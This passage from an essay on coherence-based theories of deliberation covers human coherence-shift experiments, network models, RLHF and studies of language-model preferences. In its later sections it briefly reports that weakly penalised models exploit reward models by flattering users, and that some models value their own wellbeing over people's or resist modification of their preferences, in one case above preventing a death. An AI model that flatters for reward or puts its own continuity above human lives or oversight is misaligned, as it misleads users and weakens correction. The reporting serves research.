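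This is the most plausible response, but DECO can't supply those reasons. Caligula's victims appear in his network only as means to his fun. A modeller could add their survival as a high-priority goal, and the program would then reject torture. But their survival isn't one of Caligula's goals, so the modeller would add it because people's lives matter, which is a substantive judgment.

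## Experiments on how people's goals and preferences shift during a decision

Psychologists have studied whether people's wants become more coherent while they are making a decision. This is a different question from what people ought to want, which is the subject of Caligula's case.

Suppose someone has two job offers, one with a better salary and one with a shorter commute. If salary and commute matter equally, the jobs tie, and with DECO's default weights both considerations settle at an activation of about 0.48. Now suppose the better-paid job is also in a livelier part of town, and location matters as much as salary or commute. The activation of salary rises to 0.55 and that of commute falls to 0.37, although neither has anything to do with location. A weighted sum would add location to the better-paid job's score and leave the values of salary and commute unchanged.

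Constraint-satisfaction models therefore predict, unlike fixed-weight accounts, that as people move towards a choice they will think more highly of whatever favours it and less highly of whatever counts against it. Psychologists call this a *coherence shift*.

### A libel case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked UCLA students to judge an invented lawsuit. A software company called Quest went bankrupt after an investor, Jack Smith, posted a pessimistic message about it online, and it is suing him for libel. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether the message was true, whether Smith acted out of spite, and whether the Internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

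In the first experiment, 54 students rated similar claims in unconnected stories before they had heard of the case. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the claims again. Holyoak and Simon's main analysis excluded six students who changed sides partway through. The other 48 split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, but three quarters of them gave one of the two highest confidence ratings.

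On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour Quest, students who later sided with Quest began at an average of 0.37, and those who later sided with Smith began at −0.20. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap grew from 0.57 to 2.98. Views on all six points moved toward the verdict.

Ordinary one-way reasoning could explain part of this. Perhaps each student sided with whoever had more of the arguments that the student found persuasive. But then a student's opinion of the newspaper analogy should not predict their opinion of Smith's motives. Only two of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive before the students read the case, but 20 were afterwards.

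Those correlations could still come from existing differences among the students, such as how sympathetic they were to companies in general. To address this, the third experiment randomly varied one fact between students. Of its 80 students, 32 read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism, 32 read that he had a history of harming and libelling companies, and 16 did not see the case. Quest won 28 per cent of the verdicts when Smith had a good record and 78 per cent when he had a bad one. Opinions on points other than his motive also diverged, starting at about the same level in both groups and ending at −0.71 when his record was good and 0.93 when it was bad.

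The results for individual questions are less striking than the averages. Smith's record made a significant difference to whether students thought his message was true, whether it had caused the bankruptcy and whether he had broken a company rule. But a dishonest record is a fair reason to doubt someone on at least some of these points. It has no bearing on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper or needs regulating, so only a coherence shift could explain an effect on those two judgments. The evidence is weakest there, because the differences were in the predicted direction but not significant.

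Holyoak and Simon tested whether Smith's record had simply damaged his credibility. They compared statistical models in which his record influenced several points directly with a model in which it directly influenced only his apparent motive, which in turn influenced the verdict and everything else. The second model fitted better, but it fitted well only after they added a connection, suggested by the data, between two of the points.

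The researchers also gave the students a second case, about staff bonuses at an Internet company, in which the newspaper and telephone analogies came up again. In the dispute over who deserved credit for the company's profits, students who had read about the bad Smith were slightly more inclined to agree with whichever side used the newspaper analogy. The effect on their verdicts was not significant.

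Holyoak and Simon showed that a network based on ECHO could reproduce the general pattern. They gave an imaginary juror a slightly stronger objection to regulating the Internet (a link of −0.02 to the special unit) and weak opinions on every other point (links of 0.01). After the network settled, the verdict for Smith had an activation of 0.92, and the juror accepted all of Smith's arguments and rejected all of Quest's. The students' views on regulation also predicted their verdicts in two of the three experiments. Holyoak and Simon chose the links themselves, so the simulation shows that such a network can produce these shifts, but not that the students had one like it.

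### Choosing between two jobs

The libel case is about facts and law, but Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, used a decision much more like Howard's. They asked 80 students to imagine that they were about to graduate and to rate how desirable various job features were and how much weight each deserved. The students then received offers from two companies. Bonnie's Best paid $40,800 and gave generous holidays, but offered a cubicle and a 40-minute commute. Splendor paid $39,400 and gave little holiday, but offered a private office and an 18-minute commute.

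The researchers also put one of the jobs in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. When Splendor had the fun location, 92 per cent of the students chose it, and when it had the dull one, 72 per cent chose Bonnie's Best.

Students who chose Splendor now also gave more weight to a private office and a short commute than those who chose Bonnie's Best, although the two groups had not differed reliably on these before. The weight given to salary did not shift significantly. Taken together, the desirability ratings also shifted in favour of the chosen job.

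Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak conclude that a single strong consideration can change how people value unrelated ones. This is probably right, but they compared students by the job they chose rather than by the location they were assigned. More than a quarter of those offered the Splendor job in the dull area took it anyway, presumably because they already cared about offices and commutes. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups would have shown the effect of location more directly.

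The result is also a problem for some models in which a decision builds up over time. In decision field theory, for example, a person's attention moves among the considerations, and the evidence for each option accumulates until one is far enough ahead. Such a model predicts that preferences for the options will diverge, but Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak point out that it doesn't predict any change in how people value the considerations. They did not fit decision field theory to their data, so their argument is only about what the theory leaves out.

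### Before the decision or after it

An older theory, Leon Festinger's cognitive dissonance theory, also predicts that people will revalue their options. It holds that people who have committed to a choice feel uncomfortable about its drawbacks and play them down. If preferences shift only after commitment, the shifts help people live with a decision but can't have influenced it.

Holyoak and Simon tested this with 30 of the students in their first experiment. They told these students to wait for another judge's ruling in a related case before reaching a verdict, and meanwhile to say which way they were leaning and rate the arguments. The students then learned that there would be no ruling and that they should decide for themselves. Nearly all of the shift had already appeared in the ratings they gave while waiting.

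But these students had stated their leaning just before rating the arguments, which may have committed them to it. Only six of the 30 later changed sides. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak avoided this problem in a second experiment with 80 new students and no difference in location. They told the students that a corporation might buy one of the two companies, which would eliminate the job there, and collected the ratings before asking whether the students leaned either way.

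The results were mixed. Before the final choice, students who went on to choose Bonnie's Best shifted their ratings significantly towards that job, while those who went on to choose Splendor hardly changed theirs. When the researchers combined desirability with weight, the Splendor group did shift significantly, but only after the final choice, as Festinger would have predicted.

J. Edward Russo and colleagues had studied the timing differently in the 1990s. Their participants learned about two options one feature at a time, and after each feature they said which option it favoured and which was ahead so far. People tended to interpret a new feature as favouring the current leader, which Russo called predecisional distortion. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak considered this the best evidence then available that people reshape their preferences before they choose. But they objected that the method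 measured how good each feature seemed and not how much weight it had, and that questioning people at every step might disturb their natural way of deciding. Someone who has to keep naming a leader may well pick one sooner than they otherwise would.

*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) reports similar shifts in a complicated legal case, regardless of the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When participants changed their minds about the verdict, their view of the facts changed to match. It seems safe to conclude that people often revalue considerations before they commit to a decision, but not that they always do.

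### How soon the shifts fade

If deliberation really changes what people want, the change should outlast the decision. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job experiment and asked for the ratings again later, after telling the students that neither job was still available. In their first experiment, 28 students gave the last ratings after a week. In the second, 82 students made two choices in a row and gave the last ratings 10 to 15 minutes later.

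The table shows how far the average desirability ratings favoured the job each student chose, on a scale from −5 to 5.

| Choice | Before the offers | At the decision | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie's Best or Splendor, one week | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Bonnie's Best or Splendor, up to 15 minutes | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Grand Value or Zacks, 10 minutes | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.01 |

The shift had disappeared after a week. Simon and colleagues report that in the second experiment it had disappeared within 15 minutes in three of the four groups. In the largest group, the students who chose Bonnie's Best (about 52 of the 82), preference for the job's features was still far above its starting level. They suggest that giving up a private office and a short commute for money may have made these students think harder about their choice.

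The weights are a better guide to goals than the desirability ratings because they measure how much something matters to a person. In the first experiment, students rated the weights from 0 to 8. The features on which the chosen job was better and those on which it was worse both began at 5.7. They were at 5.9 and 4.57 at the decision, and at 5.16 and 4.75 a week later. The gap shrank from 1.33 to 0.41 but didn't close, and the features on which the chosen job was worse did not significantly regain their importance. With only 28 students, this could easily be chance, but the first experiment doesn't show a complete return to the original weights.

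The wording of the questions may also have made the shifts look more temporary than they were. Before the offers and after the delay, the researchers asked how desirable it was to work in a cubicle, but at the decision they asked about working in a cubicle at Bonnie's Best. Some students may have rated the cubicle together with the salary that came with it, then stopped doing so when the question no longer mentioned the company. Simon and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but doubt that it could explain why so many features moved in the predicted direction. The ratings that stayed high after 15 minutes support their view, because the question no longer named the company by then.

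Simon and colleagues think a network model should lead us to expect the fading. A decision changes the units' temporary activations but not the longer-lasting weights of the links. DECO's priorities also stay fixed while it settles, so the fading is evidence against treating a goal's settled activation as its lasting importance to the person.

The shifts may last longer in other circumstances. Simon and colleagues expect people to learn something lasting when they face unfamiliar choices, as first-time parents do when they buy a pushchair. They also expect shifts to persist or return when people keep going over a decision they regret, such as buying a particular car. They tested neither prediction, and the students had nothing at stake, since they knew the jobs were imaginary.

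### From features of a job to final goals

None of these experiments measured a final goal. Most people want a short commute for the sake of something else, such as time at home. A student who gives less weight to commuting after choosing Bonnie's Best may value time at home as much as before. An instrumentalist can accept that people change their minds about means.

The preferences also never reversed. Students who chose the job with the cubicle grew to mind cubicles less, but they didn't come to prefer them to private offices. Simon and colleagues say the shifts amplified preferences people already had. DECO, by contrast, can turn a goal with full priority into one the person rejects. The closest parallel in the experiments is the libel case, though it involved students' opinions about an argument rather than things they wanted. At first, students thought that both the newspaper and the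 telephone analogies were fairly good, but by the end they had turned against whichever one hurt their side.

During the Persian Gulf War, Barbara Spellman and colleagues studied attitudes closer to people's values, including pacifism, which is a basic commitment for some people. As Holyoak and Simon describe the study, people who came to view Saddam Hussein more negatively also tended to become less supportive of pacifism. However, the study was observational, and someone could reasonably decide that pacifism is mistaken after watching one country invade another.

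A direct test would ask people how much they value something for its own sake, such as family life or artistic achievement, then follow them through a real decision that puts it at risk, and ask them again months later. It would also have to distinguish people who had stopped wanting it from those who still wanted it but had given up hope of getting it.

### Glöckner and Betsch's model

The psychologists Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch turned the network idea into a model with exact predictions, called the parallel constraint satisfaction model, or PCS. Researchers usually test it on problems such as choosing between two stocks on the advice of several experts. Each expert predicts whether each stock will do well, and the participant knows how often each expert has been right.

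The network has a unit for each expert and each stock. A constantly active unit, like DECO's special unit, supports each expert according to how far their record exceeds chance. The parameter *P* controls how sharply the model distinguishes good experts from mediocre ones. Experts have positive links to the stocks they recommend and negative links to those they warn against. Activation flows both ways, so a stock that is ahead raises the activation of the experts who recommended it.

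One problem in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (Forst and Glöckner, 2026) shows how PCS differs from competing models. Expert 1, who is right 94 per cent of the time, recommends both stock A and stock B. Expert 2, who is right 79 per cent of the time, recommends only stock B. Experts 3 and 4, who are right 73 and 63 per cent of the time, recommend only stock A.

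| Model | Choice | Source of confidence | Source of decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best: follow the best expert who distinguishes the stocks | B | That expert's record | Number of mental steps |
| Equal weights: count the recommendations | A, by 3 to 2 | Difference between the counts | Number of mental steps |
| Weighted adding: count each expert by how far they beat chance | A, since 0.23 + 0.13 is more than 0.29 | Difference between the sums | Number of mental steps |
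| PCS | The stock whose unit settles higher | Difference between the two activations | Number of rounds until the network settles |

The most distinctive prediction of PCS is about decision time. If people add up the evidence step by step, an extra expert should always slow them down. In PCS, an extra expert who agrees with the leading side can help the network settle sooner. In *Decisions beyond boundaries*, Glöckner and Betsch found that extra information could make people decide faster when it made the information as a whole more coherent, and that people decided more slowly as coherence fell.

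Forst and Glöckner gave 60 such problems to 128 people online, telling 67 to decide quickly and intuitively and 61 to take their time and reflect. PCS was the best of the competing models for most people in both groups. It should have described the second group less well if careful thought relies on a different process, such as working through the experts one by one. The people who took their time chose the statistically better stock more often, and their response times and confidence matched PCS more closely. This is evidence that coherence explains more than gut feelings, contrary to what Thagard's contrast between intuition and calculation might suggest.

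People often claim that PCS predicts choices with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Alexander Danvers gives this figure in a report for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) on a talk by Glöckner, and adds that accuracy reached 97 per cent in some conditions. He does not say which studies the numbers come from. They concern which option an individual picks in laboratory problems, where the researcher has already specified the evidence and its reliability. A coin toss would predict half of the choices correctly in a problem with two options. The figures don't measure how well anyone could predict whether Howard will move to Harvard.

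Accurately predicting choices is also weak evidence for PCS in particular, because other models often predict the same choices. The 2014 study *What is adaptive about adaptive decision making?* compared PCS with the theory that people switch between several simple strategies. Both correctly predicted that people would choose differently when the structure of the problem changed. The researchers therefore also measured decision times, confidence and eye movements. Forst and Glöckner compared the models on several measures for the same reason.

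Because activation flows back to the experts, PCS also predicts coherence shifts. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2009), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, asked people how reliable they thought clues were for forecasting the weather or judging which of two cities was larger. In three experiments, the clues that supported the favoured answer came to seem more reliable. Simple strategies such as take-the-best don't predict this because they treat a clue's reliability as fixed. It is still unclear what makes the shifts larger or smaller. In a 2026 conference abstract, Münch reports deriving predictions about individual clues from what may be the first PCS simulation aimed specifically at these shifts.

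All of these tests use problems with a fixed goal, such as picking the better stock. They support the idea that people combine information roughly as a network does, but don't test whether people revise goals the same way.

### Adjustment or bias

Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, hold that the same process produces both good reasoning and bias. They illustrate its benefits with a smudged word whose first and last letters could each be a B or a D, and whose middle letter could be an E or an F. A reader sees "bed" at once, because it is the only combination that makes an English word. The reader has used the conclusion (the word) to interpret the evidence (the letters) correctly.

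They judge reasoning by three informal norms. A conclusion should depend only on relevant considerations, a consideration should keep its value unless something relevant changes it, and reasoning should run from premises to conclusions, not the reverse. Coherence shifts often break the second and third norms. Reading the smudged word also appears to break the third, but we would hardly call that a mistake, because knowing which words exist is a good reason to read an unclear letter one way.

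Simon and Read describe a study in which people's reasoning is harder to defend. Participants judged whether a student, Debbie Miller, had cheated in an exam. Some of them learned that a drunk driver had killed her brother. They became more sympathetic to her, more inclined to think she hadn't cheated, and more likely to interpret the facts in her favour. Her brother's death is a reason to be kind to her, but it isn't evidence about whether she cheated. In a companion study, people who read that cheating was rampant at the university became more likely to find her guilty. This is a less clear case of bias, since widespread cheating is some evidence that any particular student cheated.

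Preferences are different because there may be no fact for people to get wrong. A student who has never had a job may not know how much a short commute matters to her, and may work it out by considering real offers. If she decides that she can accept a 40-minute bus ride, she hasn't misjudged any evidence. Millgram and Thagard could say that she has followed their recommendation to assess her aims and options together.

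The location of the office can push her towards either view of commuting. If the job with the long commute is near good restaurants, she decides that commuting doesn't matter much, and if the other job is, she decides that it matters a great deal, though she has learned nothing about commuting in either case. The location then counts twice, once for itself and again through its effect on how she values the commute.

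Suppose the two jobs are equally good except that one has a better location, which is worth $1,000 a year to her. Once the location puts that job ahead, her other preferences shift in its favor, adding what feels like another $2,000. If the rival company now offers her $2,000 more, she will turn it down, even though by her original values she would be $1,000 better off accepting. If her preferences then return to where they began, she may regret her choice.

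Simon and colleagues suggest that the same process could lead shoppers to overpay, or to buy an expensive warranty just after choosing a product, though they did not test this. They also see an advantage in the shift, because it helps people choose confidently between two nearly equal options and, being temporary, does not bind them the next time they choose. This is a good defence of the shift as a way of ending hesitation, but it gives the student no reason to think that her new view of commuting is better than her old one.

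## How settling a network compares with learning values

Most of the shifts in the job experiments faded. In a network model, a lasting change in what someone cares about would require changing the weights, which is called *learning*. DECO doesn't learn, because the modeller sets its weights by hand. Modern neural networks get their weights by learning, so what we know about one kind of network may not apply to the other.

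### Energy and bias

Hopfield's networks show settling in its simplest form. Every unit is at either 1 or −1, and each arrangement of the units has an *energy*:

*E* = −½ Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ* − Σ*ᵢ* *bᵢ sᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the activation of unit *i*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link between *i* and *j*, and *bᵢ* is a constant input to unit *i*, called its *bias*. The factor of ½ corrects for counting each pair twice.

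A goal's priority in DECO is a bias, because the goal's link to the special unit gives it a constant input. Energy is the negative of harmony, so the arrangement with the lowest energy is also the division with the highest *W*.

For the man torn between his career and his family, both packages have an energy of −8 when neither goal has a priority. With priorities of 1 for his career and 1.1 for his family, the career package has an energy of −7.9 and the family package −8.1.

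A Hopfield network sets one unit at a time to whichever value its input favours, so it can get stuck at a local maximum of harmony. If the man starts with the career package, no single change would raise harmony, so he stays with his career.

### Letting the weights change

In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed the *Boltzmann machine*, which adds randomness to Hopfield's network. A unit usually follows its input but sometimes does the opposite, so the network keeps moving between arrangements. It spends more time in arrangements with lower energy. The time spent in each is proportional to *e*^(−*E*/*T*), where *E* is the arrangement's energy and *T* sets the amount of randomness.

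If *T* is 1, the man's network spends 1.22 times as long in the family package as in the career package. This is a more sensible result for priorities of 1 and 1.1 than DECO's, which was to reject his career.

The Boltzmann machine also has a rule for learning its weights from examples:

Δ*wᵢⱼ* = η(⟨*sᵢsⱼ*⟩ in the data − ⟨*sᵢsⱼ*⟩ in the network)

Δ*bᵢ* = η(⟨*sᵢ*⟩ in the data − ⟨*sᵢ*⟩ in the network)

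The angle brackets mean an average, and η is the step size. The link between two units becomes more positive if they agree more often in the examples than when the network runs by itself, and more negative if they agree less often.

Suppose we look back at ten of Howard's holidays. Six were exciting but not comfortable, two were comfortable but not exciting, one was both and one was neither. The network starts with no link and no biases, so its averages are all zero, and we use a step size of 0.1.

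| | Average in the data | Average in the network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement × comfort | −0.6 | 0 | Link: −0.06 |
| Excitement | 0.4 | 0 | Bias: +0.04 |
| Comfort | −0.4 | 0 | Bias: −0.04 |

After one update, the link has DECO's default weight for full incompatibility, and excitement has the weight we have been using for full priority. I chose the holidays to produce these weights. If we keep updating with the same ten holidays, the link approaches −0.62 and the biases approach 0.27 and −0.27. The network then produces the four kinds of holiday as often as Howard took them.

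This way, the modeller doesn't have to guess the weights, but they mean something different from DECO's. A negative link in DECO means that one goal hinders the other, whereas the learned negative link means only that Howard seldom had both, perhaps because holidays that offer both are expensive. Comfort's negative bias might mean that he dislikes comfort, or that someone else booked the trips.

Learning also involves a kind of settling, because the network has to run with fixed weights to produce the averages that the learning rule uses. But the rule only makes the network resemble the examples, so if Howard's holidays reflected a muddled set of goals, a network that learned from them perfectly would have the same muddled goals.

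### Learning from human comparisons

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first adjust its weights, often many billions of them, until it predicts existing text well. They then train it further, commonly in two stages, to give the kinds of answers people want.

In the first stage, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

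*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Suppose someone chooses B. If we could adjust the two scores directly, a step of size 0.1 would lower A's score by 0.073 and raise B's by the same amount. If the person had chosen A, the step would have raised A's score and lowered B's by only 0.027. As in the Boltzmann machine, the size of the change depends on the gap between what happened and what the network predicted. In practice, training adjusts weights that all the scores share, so a choice between two answers about holidays can also affect the score of an answer about jobs.

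In the second stage, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose A and B were equally likely at first and A scores one point higher. If β is 1, A becomes 2.7 times as likely as B. If β is 0.25, it becomes 55 times as likely. A weak penalty lets the language model exploit mistakes in the reward model, for example by flattering the user if flattery scores well.

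Some methods train on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and developers also use other signals, such as whether code passes its tests. In each case, the language model learns which answers win approval or pass a check. Someone who asks whether to move to Harvard may get a warm and balanced reply because people chose replies like that, so we can infer little from it about what the language model would count as a good life.

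### What language models share with DECO

| | DECO | Language model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting considerations | Traded off by degree | Traded off by degree |
| Ranking of goals | Depends on what else is in the network | No fixed list, and choices vary with the request |
| Representation of a goal | One labelled unit | Spread over many units, if there is one at all |
| Source of the weights | The modeller | Training on text, human choices and other signals |
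| Computation | Repeated updates until activations stop changing | A fixed series of layers for each piece of text |
| What the process improves | Fit among the listed elements | Prediction of text, then scores from outside |

The similarities in the first two rows are real but weak, because almost any system that weighs several considerations at once would have them. The third row matters most for the theory of deliberation. We can delete the unit for Howard's wish for prestige from DECO and see whether the network still favors moving, but a language model has no such unit to delete and no list of final goals for a search to accept or reject.

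The last row has at least one partial exception. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of training in which a language model improves by making its own responses more coherent. Responses are coherent if an earlier version of the model judges each to be predictable from the others. Fit is the target of learning here, but it is fit among responses, and what counts as fitting depends on the earlier version's habits.

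### Measuring a language model's preferences

A language model might have a stable pattern of preferences even without labelled goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern in 23 language models. They distinguish a reward model from whatever values the trained language model has.

Researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each language model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. For each pair they tested, they repeated the question and swapped the order of the options to estimate the probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they used a procedure that picked the most informative ones.

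They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

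Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence by how decisive the answers were, how often preferences formed cycles, and how well the fitted utilities predicted choices. All three improved with capability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the diner's preferences among three dishes, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss had decided each pair.

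The more capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models had more similar preferences. They were also more opposed to AIs gaining coercive power and to future changes in their own preferences, though the researchers say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

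The ten-to-one figure is less precise than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve *U* = *a* ln *N* + *b* to each kind of outcome, where *N* is the number of lives. If two countries have the same slope *a*, ten lives in one equal one life in the other when their values of *b* differ by about 2.3*a*. An error of only 0.7*a* in that difference would double or halve the exchange rate.

This is also a weaker kind of coherence than Millgram and Thagard's, because it requires the outcomes to form an ordering but not to support one another. Caligula could easily meet this requirement, and so could a program that always chose the option with the shorter description.

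One of their experiments comes closer to facilitation. They wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. The more capable the model, the more closely the value it assigned to a starting situation matched the value of the endings that were likely to follow. When the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, the pattern disappeared. This looks like ordinary reasoning from ends to means, which an instrumentalist would expect. The experiment doesn't test whether having the means made the ending more attractive, as the symmetry principle predicts.

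The researchers could also predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activations, and did so more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the preferences have some distributed representation, though information can be present in a network without influencing its choices.

### Whether the preferences are stable

A forced choice can suggest a preference where there is none. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a language model can also answer that it is indifferent. This is a serious problem for claims that language models value lives differently depending on the country. But it may not settle the matter, because a model might have learned to call all lives equal while still favouring some in other choices.

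Khan and colleagues also found that superficial changes to a survey, such as reversing the order of the answers, often changed a language model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that asking about moral preferences in several phrasings revealed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would miss.

Rewording may not be the main problem, however, because the preferences Mazeika and colleagues found held up when they rephrased their questions and translated them into seven languages. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five language models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with those from a neutral version.

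In a test of preferences among 15 countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons for one language model, while paraphrasing did so in only 3 of 30.

A repeat of the utility experiment used 50 outcomes. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, because saving lives ranked well above owing money in every task. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three tasks.

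Exchange rates were even less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five versions was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap would appear by chance, since the highest of five noisy estimates is always above the lowest, but the gap is still a good reason not to quote a single rate as a fact about a language model.

These results resemble the human experiments in which the location of an office changed how much people cared about commuting. Writing for Reddit has no bearing on the value of a life, just as a lively neighbourhood has none on the length of a bus ride. But the cause may be different, because a language model might only be predicting what its readers want to hear. Trhlik and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish this from a change in its preferences.

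Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, kept the task the same and varied the options. If someone prefers A to B, they should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A language model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

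On average, language models passed 59.5 per cent of the time, and the best passed 80.1 per cent. Most of the curves rose overall, but a single dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as failure. Unclear wording is unlikely to explain the failures, because the models chose the better outcome 97 per cent of the time when asked to compare two versions of it directly.

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, but Ajayi and colleagues did not. In their tests, the mid-sized version of GPT-5.4 did better than the full version. Letting a model reason before answering improved the scores of five of the six models they tested both with and without reasoning, and raised the smallest GPT-5.4 from 25 to 58 per cent. The sixth model, GLM-4.5, got worse. These results mildly support the view that deliberation makes preferences more coherent.

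Consistent answers would also matter less if they didn't affect anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered language models outcomes the models had ranked highly in return for better work. They conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty described later actions much better than stated preferences did. People can also say one thing and do another, but we usually have a lifetime of their behaviour to check.

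### Using language models to build coherence networks

Language models can also build the networks in place of a human modeller. Schank and Ranney's coders often built different networks from the same interview, and a program that built them consistently would remove one source of arbitrariness.

Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models could reconstruct a network's links from sentences alone. They wrote sentences to match 76 networks of 5 to 23 elements. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 0.90 for networks with few links and 0.69 for networks with many.

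Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, applied the method to real disputes. A language model extracts the main propositions and estimates how well each pair fits together, usually 25 to 50 times. Huntsman uses the median of each pair's estimates as its weight. An ordinary program then searches explicitly for the most coherent division of the propositions, whereas DECO finds it by settling.

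One example comes from the February 2025 meeting between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Six of the propositions concerned how to end the war in Ukraine. The best division put three propositions in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire on one side. The other side contained the statements that Russia had occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and broken agreements, that earlier diplomacy had failed, and that a ceasefire without guarantees was meaningless.

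As in any network without priorities, the score could not determine which side to accept. Huntsman broke the tie by treating the statement about Russia's occupation as an observation, which meant accepting everything on its side and rejecting everything on the other. The rejected propositions included the claim that diplomacy between the United States, Ukraine and Russia is the best way to achieve peace. Someone could accept the observation and still believe that claim, so the result depends heavily on the links the language model supplied.

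Huntsman also compared ChatGPT 4 with a researcher's hand-built network about the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an airliner in 1988. He judged ChatGPT's ratings to be better in the four cases where the two differed most. In one of them, the original network treated "the aircraft was an F-14" and "the aircraft was taking off" as inconsistent for technical reasons, although both could be true at the same time. He seems right about that pair, but four cases that he assessed himself are a small test.

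Taking the median of many estimates makes the network more repeatable, but it doesn't correct a mistake the language model makes every time. The language model would also be less helpful with goals. It might have noticed the missing link between Howard's salary and his family's happiness, because most families value money. But it would be describing families in general, and Howard's family might not care about money. Howard would still have to say how much prestige matters to him.

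### Agents that choose beliefs and goals together

Long before language models could build these networks, computer scientists designed software agents that used coherence to decide what to do. Many such agents have beliefs, desires and intentions. In the usual design, an agent picks a desire, forms an intention to satisfy it, and only then checks whether the intention conflicts with its other plans.

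Joseph, Sierra and Schorlemmer, in *A Coherence-Driven approach to Action Selection*, proposed that an agent choose its beliefs, desires and intentions together. The agent puts them all into one network and looks for the most coherent division into accepted and rejected. It can therefore give up a strong desire that fits badly with everything else.

Their agent calculates many of its weights from logical relations. Suppose it believes to degree 0.9 that it is raining and to degree 0.6 that the road is wet, and a single rule leads from the first belief to the second. The link between them has weight 2 × (1 − 0.9 + 0.6) − 1 = 0.4. If its belief that the road is wet had degree 0.2 instead, the weight would be −0.4. The designer doesn't have to choose each weight by hand, but still has to supply the rules and the agent's initial degrees of belief and desire.

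In Joseph and colleagues' model, too, swapping the accepted and rejected sets leaves the score unchanged. They suggest preferring the accepted set that contains the obviously true propositions, then the one that is more coherent internally, and then the larger one. The first criterion serves the same purpose as priority.

Later researchers extended the approach to norms, the rules that agents are supposed to follow. Huntsman and Thomas cite work by Joseph and Henry Prakken in 2009 on agents that agree on a norm by arguing about it, and by Natalia Criado, Elizabeth Black and Michael Luck in 2016 on resolving conflicts between norms. Coherence suits these problems because a group of agents with inconsistent rules has to give something up. But a norm is often most useful when it conflicts with an agent's goals. For example, a delivery robot would become more coherent if it dropped a speed limit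 that clashed with its schedule, but it would also become more dangerous.

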